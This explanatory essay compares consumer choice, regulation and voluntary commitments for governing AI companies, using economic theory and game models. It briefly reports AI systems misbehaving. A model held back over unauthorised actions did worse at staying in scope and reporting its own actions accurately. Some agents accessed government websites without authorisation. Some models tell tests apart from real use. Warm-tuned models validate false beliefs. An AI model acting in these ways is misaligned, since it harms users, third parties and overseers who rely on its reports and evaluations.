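# Consumer Choice, Regulation and Voluntary Commitments as Ways of Governing AI

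## The three mechanisms and how to compare them

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots, and decide how those systems behave, how much testing each new one gets and when it goes on sale. Three mechanisms can push these companies to make safer decisions. Consumer choice means individual users picking, paying for, switching or leaving AI products, which puts pressure on providers. Regulation means binding rules that a public authority sets for companies, with penalties for breaking them. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct without being legally required to.

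All three mechanisms are already in use. People who dislike one chatbot can switch to another. In 2023 the White House obtained safety promises from fifteen AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes these as the first major commitments that top AI companies made to governments. The European Union and several other jurisdictions have since passed binding AI laws.

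### A delayed release

To see how the three mechanisms differ, suppose that a company has a new chatbot model ready for sale and its safety team asks for six more weeks of testing. The team has seen the model do things nobody asked it to do and wants to know how often this happens. Each week of delay costs the company revenue, and a rival may launch first.

In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Two months later Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" in an industry where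 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Consumer choice

Under consumer choice, individual users decide only which product to use. For example, a subscriber might cancel one chatbot because it keeps inventing court cases and pay for another. Users cannot order a test or read a safety report that the company keeps private. They can influence the company's conduct only through its revenue and reputation, and a company that ignores them loses customers.

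A dissatisfied customer can leave, which economists call exit, or complain, which they call voice. Deleting a chatbot's app is exit, and posting a transcript of its bad advice and demanding a fix is voice. A user who exits faces a switching cost, which is the money, effort or stored history they lose by moving to another provider, such as two years of conversations in a chatbot's memory.

This pressure affects the release decision through the company's forecasts. Before the launch, nobody can cancel a subscription over a model they have never used, so managers have to guess how many customers will go to a rival during the six weeks and how many will leave later if the model misbehaves. Their estimates may favour waiting or shipping, depending on what users want and what they can see.

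Buyers and regulators often know less about a product's quality or risk than its seller does, a situation called information asymmetry. A chatbot's maker, for example, has its safety team's test results, while a subscriber sees only the chatbot's replies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to write, lists information that developers often do not disclose, such as the training data and the safety problems that arose during development. Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) promised to publish a report on each significant new public release, including its safety evaluations, so that users would understand what the system can and cannot do.

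A credence good is a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Medical advice from a chatbot is an example, because a patient who follows it and recovers cannot tell whether the advice helped or the illness would have passed anyway.

Consumer choice is only one way markets can influence AI companies. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) uses the broader term "market governance" for mechanisms that reduce AI risk by pricing, measuring and mitigating it, and includes insurance among them. An insurer that charges a careless chatbot maker a higher premium puts pressure on the company even if its users do nothing.

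### Regulation

Under regulation, legislatures and public agencies set the rules, which can cover almost any part of a company's conduct. They can require particular tests, make the company publish the results, or forbid a release. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine or a court order, whether or not its customers mind. For example, California's SB 53 regulates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the statute's requirement that a large developer "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for handling catastrophic risk.

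The effect on the six weeks depends on the type of rule. Under a disclosure law, the chatbot maker still chooses its release date but must tell the public how it assessed the model. SB 53 also requires the company to comply with the framework it has written. An approval system would give the release decision to an outside body. Amodei has proposed something close to this, with mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations and a power to block models whose safety measures lag behind their capabilities.

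Courts also apply legal pressure, since existing tort and contract law lets people harmed by AI seek compensation. Bengio and colleagues are unsure how well that law fits general-purpose AI, because a harm can be hard to trace to one design choice and several companies may share responsibility for it.

Public rules can also suffer from regulatory capture, in which a regulator or law comes to serve the industry it governs. An example would be a testing rule that a large AI company drafted around its own procedures and that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. In *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, Wong describes how capture might happen when lawmakers who lack technical expertise rely on the industry and write its existing principles into statute, along with the corporate priorities behind them.

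### Voluntary commitments

A chatbot maker makes a voluntary commitment when it publicly promises, without any law requiring it, to let outside experts test every model before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI laboratories design their own commitments, define the risks these address, choose the evaluation criteria and can revise the result on their own. In principle, a promise can cover anything within the company's control, including internal practices that legislators don't know about. If the company breaks its promise, it isn't fined. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, says that enforcement under industry self-regulation rests on reputation, contract and bilateral pressure. For example, journalists may report the breach, or a business partner may object.

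The most detailed promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will test for and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Meta's, for instance, sorts models into risk levels and rules out releasing one that reaches the "high" level. Many of these promises take the form described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google just promised to halt AI development* quotes their pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

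In the running case, the safety team can cite the framework if the tests show that the model has crossed a threshold, because the company has already told the public what it will do next. If the model merely has an irritating tendency to exceed its instructions, the framework may not cover the problem, and the team then has to justify its request for six weeks on the merits alone.

Competition complicates the choice of mechanism because it can create a collective action problem, in which each party would gain if all acted, but none gains by acting alone. Two chatbot makers might both prefer that everyone test for six more weeks, while each expects to lose customers if it waits by itself. Users can face the same problem. A million cancellations might change a provider's decision, but a person who cancels alone gives up a useful tool and changes nothing. Joint pledges are one attempt to solve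 this problem. On 29 September 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House, promising internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

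Companies seldom make such promises in isolation from the law. The prospect of legislation, known as regulatory threat, can lead them to regulate themselves first. A chatbot maker that adopts a testing policy while parliament debates a testing bill may be responding to the bill. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes many self-regulatory efforts as attempts to ward off direct government regulation. The White House accord allowed for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A week before the signing, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

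### Kinds of harm

Any comparison of the mechanisms depends on who suffers a harm and whether that person can see it. Users notice some harms themselves. When a chatbot writes code that crashes or cites a book that turns out not to exist, the user knows which product failed.

Other harms affect users without their noticing. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. Someone who asks such a model for reassurance gets a kind answer and has little reason to doubt it. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports a related problem: GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two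 evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting the actions it had taken. Users of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, often learn what it did from its own report, so an inaccurate report can hide the damage.

AI systems can also create externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to a transaction. When someone uses an AI system to make a fake sexual image of a classmate, the classmate bears a cost that appears in neither the developer's accounts nor the user's bill. Such harms range from small to catastrophic. OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, which involved the sites' operators against their will. At the catastrophic end, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models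 would help novices develop biological weapons. Most victims of an attack with such a weapon would be strangers to the company and its customers.

A single fault can cause all of these harms. An agent that strays outside its task might delete a file that its user needs, copy the user's private data without leaving a trace, or break into somebody else's server. Bengio and colleagues instead sort risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Their categories don't match the division by victim, because a malfunction may hurt the user or a stranger, while a fraudster uses AI to hurt somebody else deliberately.

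### Four tests

Speed is how long it takes for companies to change what they do after a risk appears, including the time needed to set up the mechanism and use it. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Wong attributes part of this slowness to democratic procedure, which requires lawmakers to hear many views and answer to voters. But a testing law already in force applies to the next release from the day it comes out. Pressure that reaches the chatbot maker in the seventh week cannot affect its choice about the first six.

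Enforceability is whether someone can detect a breach, prove it and make the company suffer for it. Suppose the chatbot maker has promised "thorough testing" and skips half of it. An employee might reveal this, but the promise is so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. A promise to wait for an outside laboratory's report would be easier to check. Consumer choice sets no rule for a company to break, so enforceability there depends on whether users can find out that a product falls short of what they wanted, and whether their leaving would hurt the company.

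The information requirement is what the person or body doing the governing must know for the mechanism to work. A user who wants the safer of two chatbots must know how safe each one is, and a regulator that wants to block a dangerous one must know which test would expose the danger. A company governing itself starts with more of this information but still lacks some. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even the developer's own evaluation could miss a dangerous capability.

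The test for protection of non-customers is whether a mechanism protects people who neither buy nor use the product, such as a pensioner whom a fraudster deceives with a cloned voice. National borders make this test harder to apply, because a company may build a system in one country and cause harm in another. A law that protects every resident of the first country may do nothing for people in the second.

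### The position in December 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, and a handful of providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, lead the field. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with a published framework at the end of 2025. Five of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published and updated fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The newest joint pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, sets out ten principles for "responsible development", and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Governments have also issued statements. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026),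 which the Dutch government published in November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The European Union, South Korea and some American states, including California, have binding laws. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024. The United States has no comparable federal law; Trump opposes one, and Duball described Congress as deadlocked in September.

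## What economic theory says each mechanism can correct

A market can supply too little safety because buyers cannot tell how safe a product is, or because most of the benefit of safety goes to people other than the buyers. These failures need different remedies, and economists worked out most of the reasoning long before companies sold chatbots.

### A safety measure that costs $3

Suppose a company sells an AI agent for $20 a month and could add a monitor that stops the agent from acting outside its task. The monitor costs $3 per user per month. It prevents $1 of expected harm to the user, such as deleted files, and $6 of expected harm to others, such as the owners of servers that the agent would have broken into. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 counts as $1.

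The monitor prevents $7 of harm for $3, so it is worth having. But a fully informed buyer who considers only their own interest will refuse it, because they would pay $3 to avoid $1 of harm to themselves. If the company builds the monitor into every subscription and charges $23, its customers can move to a rival that still charges $20. Telling them more about the monitor won't change their choice, since they already know what it is worth to them.

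Now suppose the monitor prevents $4 of harm to the user, as well as the $6 to others, but the user cannot tell whether it works. They won't pay $3 for it, although buying it would leave them $1 better off. Better information solves this problem. If a laboratory that users trust publishes a test of the monitor, they learn that it saves them $4 and they buy it.

Let *c* be the cost of a measure, *u* the harm it prevents to the user and *e* the harm it prevents to everyone else. The measure is worth having when *u* + *e* > *c*, but an informed, self-interested user buys it only when *u* > *c*. Information corrects the user's estimate of *u* but gives them no reason to count *e*. If *u* is $4 and *e* is $6, strangers get their $6 of protection only if the measure costs less than $4.

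In theory, the case for consumer choice is strongest when customers know a product's risks perfectly. They will then pay less for a risky product, which gives its maker the right incentive to reduce harm to them even without legal liability, as Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. Consumer choice also lets users pick products that suit their different needs. A novelist may want a chatbot that writes freely about violence, while a parent may pay extra for one that doesn't.

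The buyer refuses the $1 monitor because they are self-interested. Someone who cared about a stranger's loss a little more than a third as much as their own would pay the $3. However, a company often builds a safety measure into the model for all users at once, so one generous subscriber cannot decide whether it exists.

The people at risk may also be users. If the $6 of harm from each agent falls on the other subscribers, each subscriber gains $4 when all of them pay for the monitor. But a subscriber who drops out saves $3 and loses only $1 of protection. This is a collective action problem, and it remains even when every subscriber understands it.

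### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the classic account of hidden quality, models a used-car market in which quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. Owners know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

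At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which a buyer values at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2 and its value to a buyer is 3*p*/4, which is less than *p*. No cars sell, although if buyers and sellers had the same information, each sale would create half a unit of value on average.

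The market for AI has not collapsed in this way, because users can judge much of what they pay for, such as whether a chatbot writes well or answers quickly. Akerlof's argument applies better to the features they can't judge. A company that spends $3 on a monitor users can't see can't charge more than a rival that spends nothing and makes the same claims. Akerlof adds that when buyers judge each seller's goods by the group's average quality, the return on good quality goes mainly to the group. If the public judges AI agents as a class, a careful company has to share the credit with careless ones.

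Akerlof's used-car sellers know what they are selling, but an AI developer may not, especially if its model can distinguish tests from real use. In that case, requiring the developer to publish everything it knows would still leave users partly uninformed.

Akerlof describes several institutions that help when buyers cannot judge quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, so an AI company that promised to compensate users for deleted files would have a financial reason to install the monitor. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. Licensing, as with doctors, assures buyers of a minimum standard. He also warns that private institutions of this kind can lead to harmful concentrations of power.

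Brand names work only if customers eventually learn what they bought, and buyers of credence goods don't. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an existing classification of goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the older categories with petrol, whose qualities everyone knows, clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. In an earlier survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe customers who worry after a repair that they paid for work the expert never did or that they never needed. A chatbot user who pays for stronger privacy protection is in a similar position. If no leak comes to light, the user doesn't know whether the protection worked, nobody tried to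 steal the data, or a thief took it unnoticed, and so can't punish the company if the protection failed.

Even so, a market in credence goods does not have to reward cheating. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) presents a model in which customers cannot judge the service but can infer from prices and market shares whether the seller profits by cheating. Honest behaviour can then be an equilibrium, meaning that no seller gains by departing from it. A chatbot user might similarly notice that a company earns more advertising revenue the longer people chat, and give the chatbot's flattery less weight. This is demanding, because users must understand how the company makes its money. It also does not protect strangers, because a user who understands the company's incentives still has only $1 of their own at stake in the monitor.

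### Leaving and complaining

Companies also need information from users. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the choice between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Hirschman later recalled treating exit as generally no burden unless the customer felt some loyalty, and voice as typically taking time, effort and perhaps money. Customers who can leave easily will therefore tend to do so without complaining.

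A company learns little about what went wrong from exit, when customers simply leave. If 10,000 people cancel an AI subscription in one week, managers may not know whether the cause was the price, a slow update or a news story about safety. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's theory, describes voice, or complaint, as "rich in information" by comparison. Complaints also work better when the customer might leave, since a company can ignore someone who has nowhere to go. But if the most demanding customers leave first, the company loses the people most likely to explain the problem.

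Because of switching costs, some users of AI products will tolerate a fault or complain about it instead of leaving. Their complaints could give the company more detailed criticism, but it has less reason to act on them while those users keep paying. Non-customers are in an even weaker position, since someone whose server an agent has broken into can complain but has no subscription to cancel.

### Safety rules and lawsuits

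A legislature can require the $3 monitor even though no user would buy it. Every company then bears the same cost, so none loses customers by complying. If the monitor is worth $1 to each user, each user ends up $2 worse off and other people gain $6. If the people at risk are the other subscribers, the rule solves their collective action problem and leaves each of them $4 better off.

Several academics have proposed new public authorities for AI. Andrew Tutt suggested an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for algorithms, and Anton Korinek called for a new agency to regulate advanced AI. Thierer (2023), who cites both proposals in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, argues against making such controls the default.

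A rule needs enforcement to change conduct. A company that saves $3 per user by leaving out the monitor will comply only if the penalty per user, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds $3. If that chance is 10%, the penalty must exceed $30 per user.

Governments can also leave the choice of precautions to companies and make them pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, companies pay whether or not they were careless. If the agent's maker had to pay for all the harm to strangers, it would spend $3 on the monitor to avoid $6 in damages. The court would only need to determine the harm and its cause, not which monitor the company should have used.

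In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm in full, whether it would be sued at all, and how much each system costs to run.

The first consideration usually favours liability for AI, because the developer knows its own product best, but the developer's chance of avoiding a lawsuit often weighs against it. The agent's maker can recover $1 of the monitor's cost from informed users, so adding the monitor saves it money only if it would otherwise expect to pay more than $2 in damages. For that, victims must be able to win compensation for more than a third of the $6 in harm. If they can trace only a quarter of the harm to the company, it expects to pay $1.50 and leaves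 the monitor out. Shavell notes that courts can correct for this by raising damages in proportion, which here means awarding four times the harm in each successful case.

Higher damages don't help if the company cannot pay them. Suppose it has 10 million users and the $6 per user comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of a $60 billion disaster. If the company has assets of $12 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected payment falls to $1.20 per user and it again leaves the monitor out. A rule that applies before the disaster does not depend on the company's wealth in this way.

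Running costs are harder to judge. A liability system costs money only when someone suffers harm, whereas inspectors need salaries every year. But by some estimates that Shavell cites, lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Shavell concludes that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment should, in important respects, be regulated directly. AI risks vary on the same four considerations. When an agent deletes a client's accounts, the victim knows who caused the loss and the company can afford to pay, so liability may be enough. The harm from a biological attack that a chatbot helped to plan could exceed any company's assets, and victims might never learn which model the attacker used. This favours rules requiring testing and safeguards before release.

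The main weakness of such rules is that regulators don't know how much harm each party could cause. In Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), each party chooses a level of care *x*, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would cause harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Each party knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the industry and must set one standard for everyone. Its best choice is the level of care that suits the average *h*. Parties with a below-average *h* then take more care than they should, and those with an above-average *h* take less.

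In the running example, the $6 of harm to strangers per user might be an average across two products with equal numbers of users. Without the monitor, an agent that operates on other people's websites causes $12 of harm to strangers per user, and a homework tutor causes none. If the regulator requires the monitor for both, the tutor's users pay $3 to avoid $1 of harm. The agent's harm might justify far stronger precautions than the rule requires.

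Thierer similarly objects that uniform, top-down mandates are unlikely to work for AI. He adds that governments fail to keep up with accelerating technical change, which is known as the "pacing problem". He prefers soft law, meaning codes of conduct, professional standards and similar expectations that nobody can enforce directly. Under soft law, many organisations can try different practices and revise them as they learn, with courts, consumer protection law and product recalls as a backstop.

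This argument is strong where the knowledge needed is scattered and soon out of date, but less convincing for harm to strangers. A company can learn from a flexible code how to build a good monitor, but the code gives it no reason to spend $3 on one, so the backstop has to provide that reason. Thierer's position therefore depends on victims being able to identify the responsible company and on that company being able to pay.

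In Shavell's model, it is often best to combine regulation with liability, by requiring a minimum standard and also making firms pay for the harm they cause. Liability then leads riskier firms to exceed the minimum, so the regulator can set it lower and burden safe firms less. Adding liability achieves nothing if victims rarely sue or firms have few assets. An extended version of the model covers risks that the regulator understands better than the firms do. For instance, an agency with secret intelligence about weapons programmes could set a standard that corrects for developers who underestimate the danger.

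Rules can also help innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that courts make mistakes and that unpredictable lawsuits can scare firms away from useful activities. A safety standard set in advance, using information about how risky firms are, can reduce that fear. By this argument, regulation doesn't have to slow an industry down, but the regulator must be able to gather that information.

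An AI regulator would probably have to get much of this information from the companies. This can lead to regulatory capture, since a developer that supplies the estimate of *h* has an interest in making it low. An established company might also persuade the agency to require that company's $3 monitor when a new rival has an equally effective one for $1. The rule would still protect strangers, but it would cost more than necessary and keep out a competitor.

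### Promises made to prevent a law

Self-regulation avoids some of these problems because the people who write the rules already understand the product. Hemphill and Longstreet apply this argument to AI in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*. They want governments to let industries define their own best practices, and point out that companies can adopt and revise such rules much faster than governments can with formal regulations. *Allocating Law-Making Powers* models who should write an industry's rules, and finds that self-regulation becomes relatively more efficient with greater populism, polarisation and uncertainty about how public institutions will carry out the rules.

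However, a company that knows how to make its product safer does not necessarily have a motive to do so. The agent's maker may know exactly how to build the monitor and still lose $2 per user by installing it, because the monitor costs $3 per user and the maker can raise its price by only $1.

The prospect of a law can change this calculation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model consumers who can campaign for regulation at a cost. Firms can prevent such a campaign by voluntarily restraining themselves enough that the remaining benefit of a law to consumers is less than the cost of campaigning for it.

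Suppose that people at risk from the agent would have to spend the equivalent of $2 per user to win a law requiring the $3 monitor. The law would give them $6 of protection, so the campaign is worthwhile. If the company first installs a monitor that costs $1.50 and prevents $4.50 of the harm, a law would add only $1.50 of protection, and a $2 campaign is no longer worthwhile. Self-regulation under threat of a law can therefore benefit both sides. The company spends half of what the law would have required, and the people at risk get $4.50 of protection for free instead of $6 for $2.

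The result depends on what the campaign costs. If campaigning costs 50 cents, the company has to prevent more than $5.50 of the harm. If it costs $7, the company can safely do nothing. Real campaigns may be expensive because the people at risk are scattered, don't know each other, and would each prefer that someone else do the work. The company also has to make its restraint last, because if the threat of a law disappears, the company can save $1.50 per user by switching the monitor off.

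Companies can also free-ride. When an industry's good conduct averts legislation, every company benefits, including those that did nothing. A developer that signs a joint pledge and then leaves out the monitor saves money, while the others' compliance protects it from regulation and preserves its reputation. Hemphill and Longstreet acknowledge that soft law lacks effective enforcement and say it must rely on well-designed incentives. In the research they review, the most promising approach combines industry rule-making with government oversight.

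### Predictions

If these arguments are right, we should expect users to pay for or switch to safer products when they can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves. Telling them about a hidden danger should change their choices when it threatens them, but much less when it threatens strangers. If many informed users paid several dollars a month to protect strangers, that would be evidence against the assumption of self-interest. We should also expect companies to improve what users notice faster than what they don't, except where a guarantee, a trusted test or a law gives companies a financial reason to improve the hidden features.

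Economic theory predicts that voluntary commitments will become more common when legislation looks likely and weaken when it doesn't. Companies will be most willing to promise steps that cost little or that they would have taken anyway, and they will often break or weaken expensive promises that outsiders cannot check. It would be evidence against these predictions if a company kept an expensive promise for years even though outsiders could not check it, no law looked likely and rivals were ignoring their own promises.

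Economic theory predicts that regulation will make the most difference to harms that fall on non-customers, but only where companies expect to be caught and the penalty exceeds what they save by not complying. It also predicts that regulation will fit individual products badly, with low-risk developers doing unnecessary work and the riskiest ones doing too little. If companies under a well-enforced law treated non-customers no better than companies outside it did, the theoretical case for regulation would be in doubt. All these predictions consider each party's decision separately, whereas game models allow users, developers and regulators to react to each other.

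## Formal models of users, developers and regulators

Users may trust a chatbot because a regulator inspects it, and the regulator may inspect it only because users would otherwise leave. Researchers have mostly used evolutionary game theory to study decisions that depend on each other in this way. Players in these models follow a strategy, receive a payoff and sometimes copy someone who is doing better, rather than working out the best move in advance. Strategies with high payoffs therefore spread. Under the usual rule, a player with payoff *f*₁ copies a player with payoff *f*₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁))). If *β* is zero, the player copies half the time regardless of payoffs. If *β* is large, players almost always copy those who are doing better and almost never those who are doing worse. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random, so a strategy that has died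 out can return. The researchers calculate which strategies prevail in the long run.

### Three populations

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled populations of users, developers and regulators. Each game has one player from each population. The user chooses whether to adopt an AI system. The developer chooses between building a safe system and an unsafe one, and the safe one costs more. The regulator chooses whether to pay to enforce the safety rules. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI.

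The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts, using values from the simulations with low enforcement costs. The multiplier *e* describes how an unsafe system turns out for its user.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4*e* | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | 4*e* | 4 | 4 |

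If the user stays away, nobody earns anything, but the developer and regulator still pay for any safety work or enforcement.

In this version, a regulator gets 4 by doing nothing, but enforcing gives it 3.5 if the developer is safe and 3 if the developer is unsafe. Regulators therefore stop enforcing. Developers no longer expect the fine of 1.5, so they skip safety measures and save the 0.5 these would cost. A larger fine would make no difference, because regulators would not impose it.

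The user's choice depends on *y*, the share of developers who are safe. A safe system gives the user a benefit *b*, and an unsafe one gives *e* times *b*. (Here *e* covers only the user's own outcome, not harm to strangers as in the earlier monitor example.) The expected benefit of adopting is *yb* + (1 − *y*)*eb*, which is positive when *y* > −*e*/(1 − *e*).

If *b* is 4 and *e* is −1, a user loses 4 by adopting an unsafe system, so adoption is worthwhile only if more than half of developers are safe. With 60% safe, the user expects to gain 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8. If *e* is −4 instead, the user loses 16 with an unsafe system, and the threshold rises to 80%. With 60% safe, the user now expects to lose 4. If *e* is positive, an unsafe system is still better than none, so users adopt even when every developer is unsafe.

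Without enforcement, everyone uses unsafe AI if *e* is positive, and nobody uses AI if *e* is negative. Users who avoid AI protect themselves but don't make it safer. Users cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones, so a developer who pays for safety gains no extra customers, much as in Akerlof's used-car market.

### Making enforcement pay

A government could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of punishing a developer by 1.5, and enforcement costs 0.5. If all users adopt AI, regulators gain from enforcing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. As more developers become safe, regulators stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns. Alalawi and colleagues found cycles of this kind when *e* was positive. When it was negative, the reward produced no lasting adoption in their simulations of finite populations.

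Their other solution is conditional trust, in which users adopt only if regulators have a good reputation. A regulator who neglects enforcement then saves 0.5 but loses the income of 4 that adoption brings. So regulators enforce, developers build safely to avoid the fine, and users adopt. When enforcement costs were low, conditional trust worked whether *e* was positive or negative.

Conditional trust did not work reliably when enforcement cost 5, because a regulator would spend 5 to earn 4 even if every user adopted and every developer was safe. In some of these simulations it also reduced adoption, because users avoided systems that would have benefited them. In this model, consumer choice can support regulation only if inspecting AI costs regulators less than they would lose if users left.

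The result also depends on which options users have. In the conditional version, users can follow the regulator's reputation or never adopt, but they cannot adopt regardless of reputation. A user who did adopt regardless would also get 4 whenever regulators do their job, without the effort of following their record, so such carelessness could spread. With the payoffs in the table, regulators would keep enforcing as long as more than an eighth of users were ready to leave, because an eighth of a regulator's income of 4 equals the cost of enforcement. That share is encouragingly small, but those users must know how well regulators work.

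### Journalists as investigators

Users might learn this from the media. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) adds a population of commentators, who can investigate at a cost or make an uninformed recommendation. Suppose an uninformed commentator is wrong half the time, and commentators gain 1 in reputation for being right and lose 1 for being wrong. If all users follow the recommendations, investigating raises a commentator's expected payoff by 1 before costs, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1. If it costs 5, the gain and loss must add up to more than 10 to make it worthwhile.

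The effect depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they investigate developers, users avoid the unsafe ones, who then earn nothing, while a safe developer earns 3.5. Developers therefore build safely without any fine, and regulators stop enforcing because they are no longer needed. Consumer choice is strongest in this case because users can respond to each developer separately. If commentators investigate regulators, enforcement remains necessary. The safe outcome is stable if commentators profit from investigating, the regulator's income exceeds the cost of enforcement, and the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

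Balabanova and colleagues assume that an investigation always finds the truth, but a journalist who could not see inside a company would be less effective. The users they model also follow a warning even if the unsafe system would have been worth having. This assumption fits harms to the user better than harms to other people.

### Trusting and checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models chatbot use as a repeated game in which users can check the chatbot's work, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users in the model always adopt the system and never check it, some never adopt it, and some check every time and stop using it after a bad result. Others check until they have seen several good results in a row, then check only occasionally. Another group checks less after repeated bad results have put them off.

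In one set of simulations, a sale is worth 4 to the developer in each of ten rounds, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. But a user who checks buys from the unsafe developer only once, earning it an average of 0.39 per round. If everyone tries the product, unsafe development is therefore more profitable only when more than about 89% of users never check, so checking by little more than a tenth of users can protect the rest.

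That minority is hard to maintain. If each check lowers a user's payoff by 1, a user who checks every time loses 1 per round. One who checks three times and then one time in four loses 0.475 on average, and one who never checks loses nothing. Users therefore face a collective action problem. While systems are safe, those who never check do best and others copy them, until so few people check that developers can drop the safety work. In simulations of very large populations, all developers became safe when the loss per check was small. At a loss of 0.5, the population cycled between safe and unsafe development, and at a loss of 1 most users eventually stopped using AI.

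When Bashir and colleagues let players learn by trial and error instead of copying, safety was more robust. When players experimented often, 56% of developers remained safe even at a checking cost of 2.

If the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety, safe development is stable even if nobody checks. However, if unsafe AI harms its users, a population in which nobody adopts AI can also stay that way. Bashir and colleagues build the penalty into the payoffs and have no separate population of regulators, so they leave out regulators' temptation to save money on enforcement. They also assume that a check shows whether the system was safe, which is unrealistic for credence goods such as privacy protection.

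### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play user, developer and regulator, and told them the payoffs from the three-population model. In single games, conditional trust made OpenAI's GPT-4o more trusting and compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large: users did not adopt, developers were unsafe and regulators did not enforce, even when enforcement was cheap. Over ten rounds, compliance by GPT-4o's developers and regulators started high and declined, while Mistral's dipped and then recovered.

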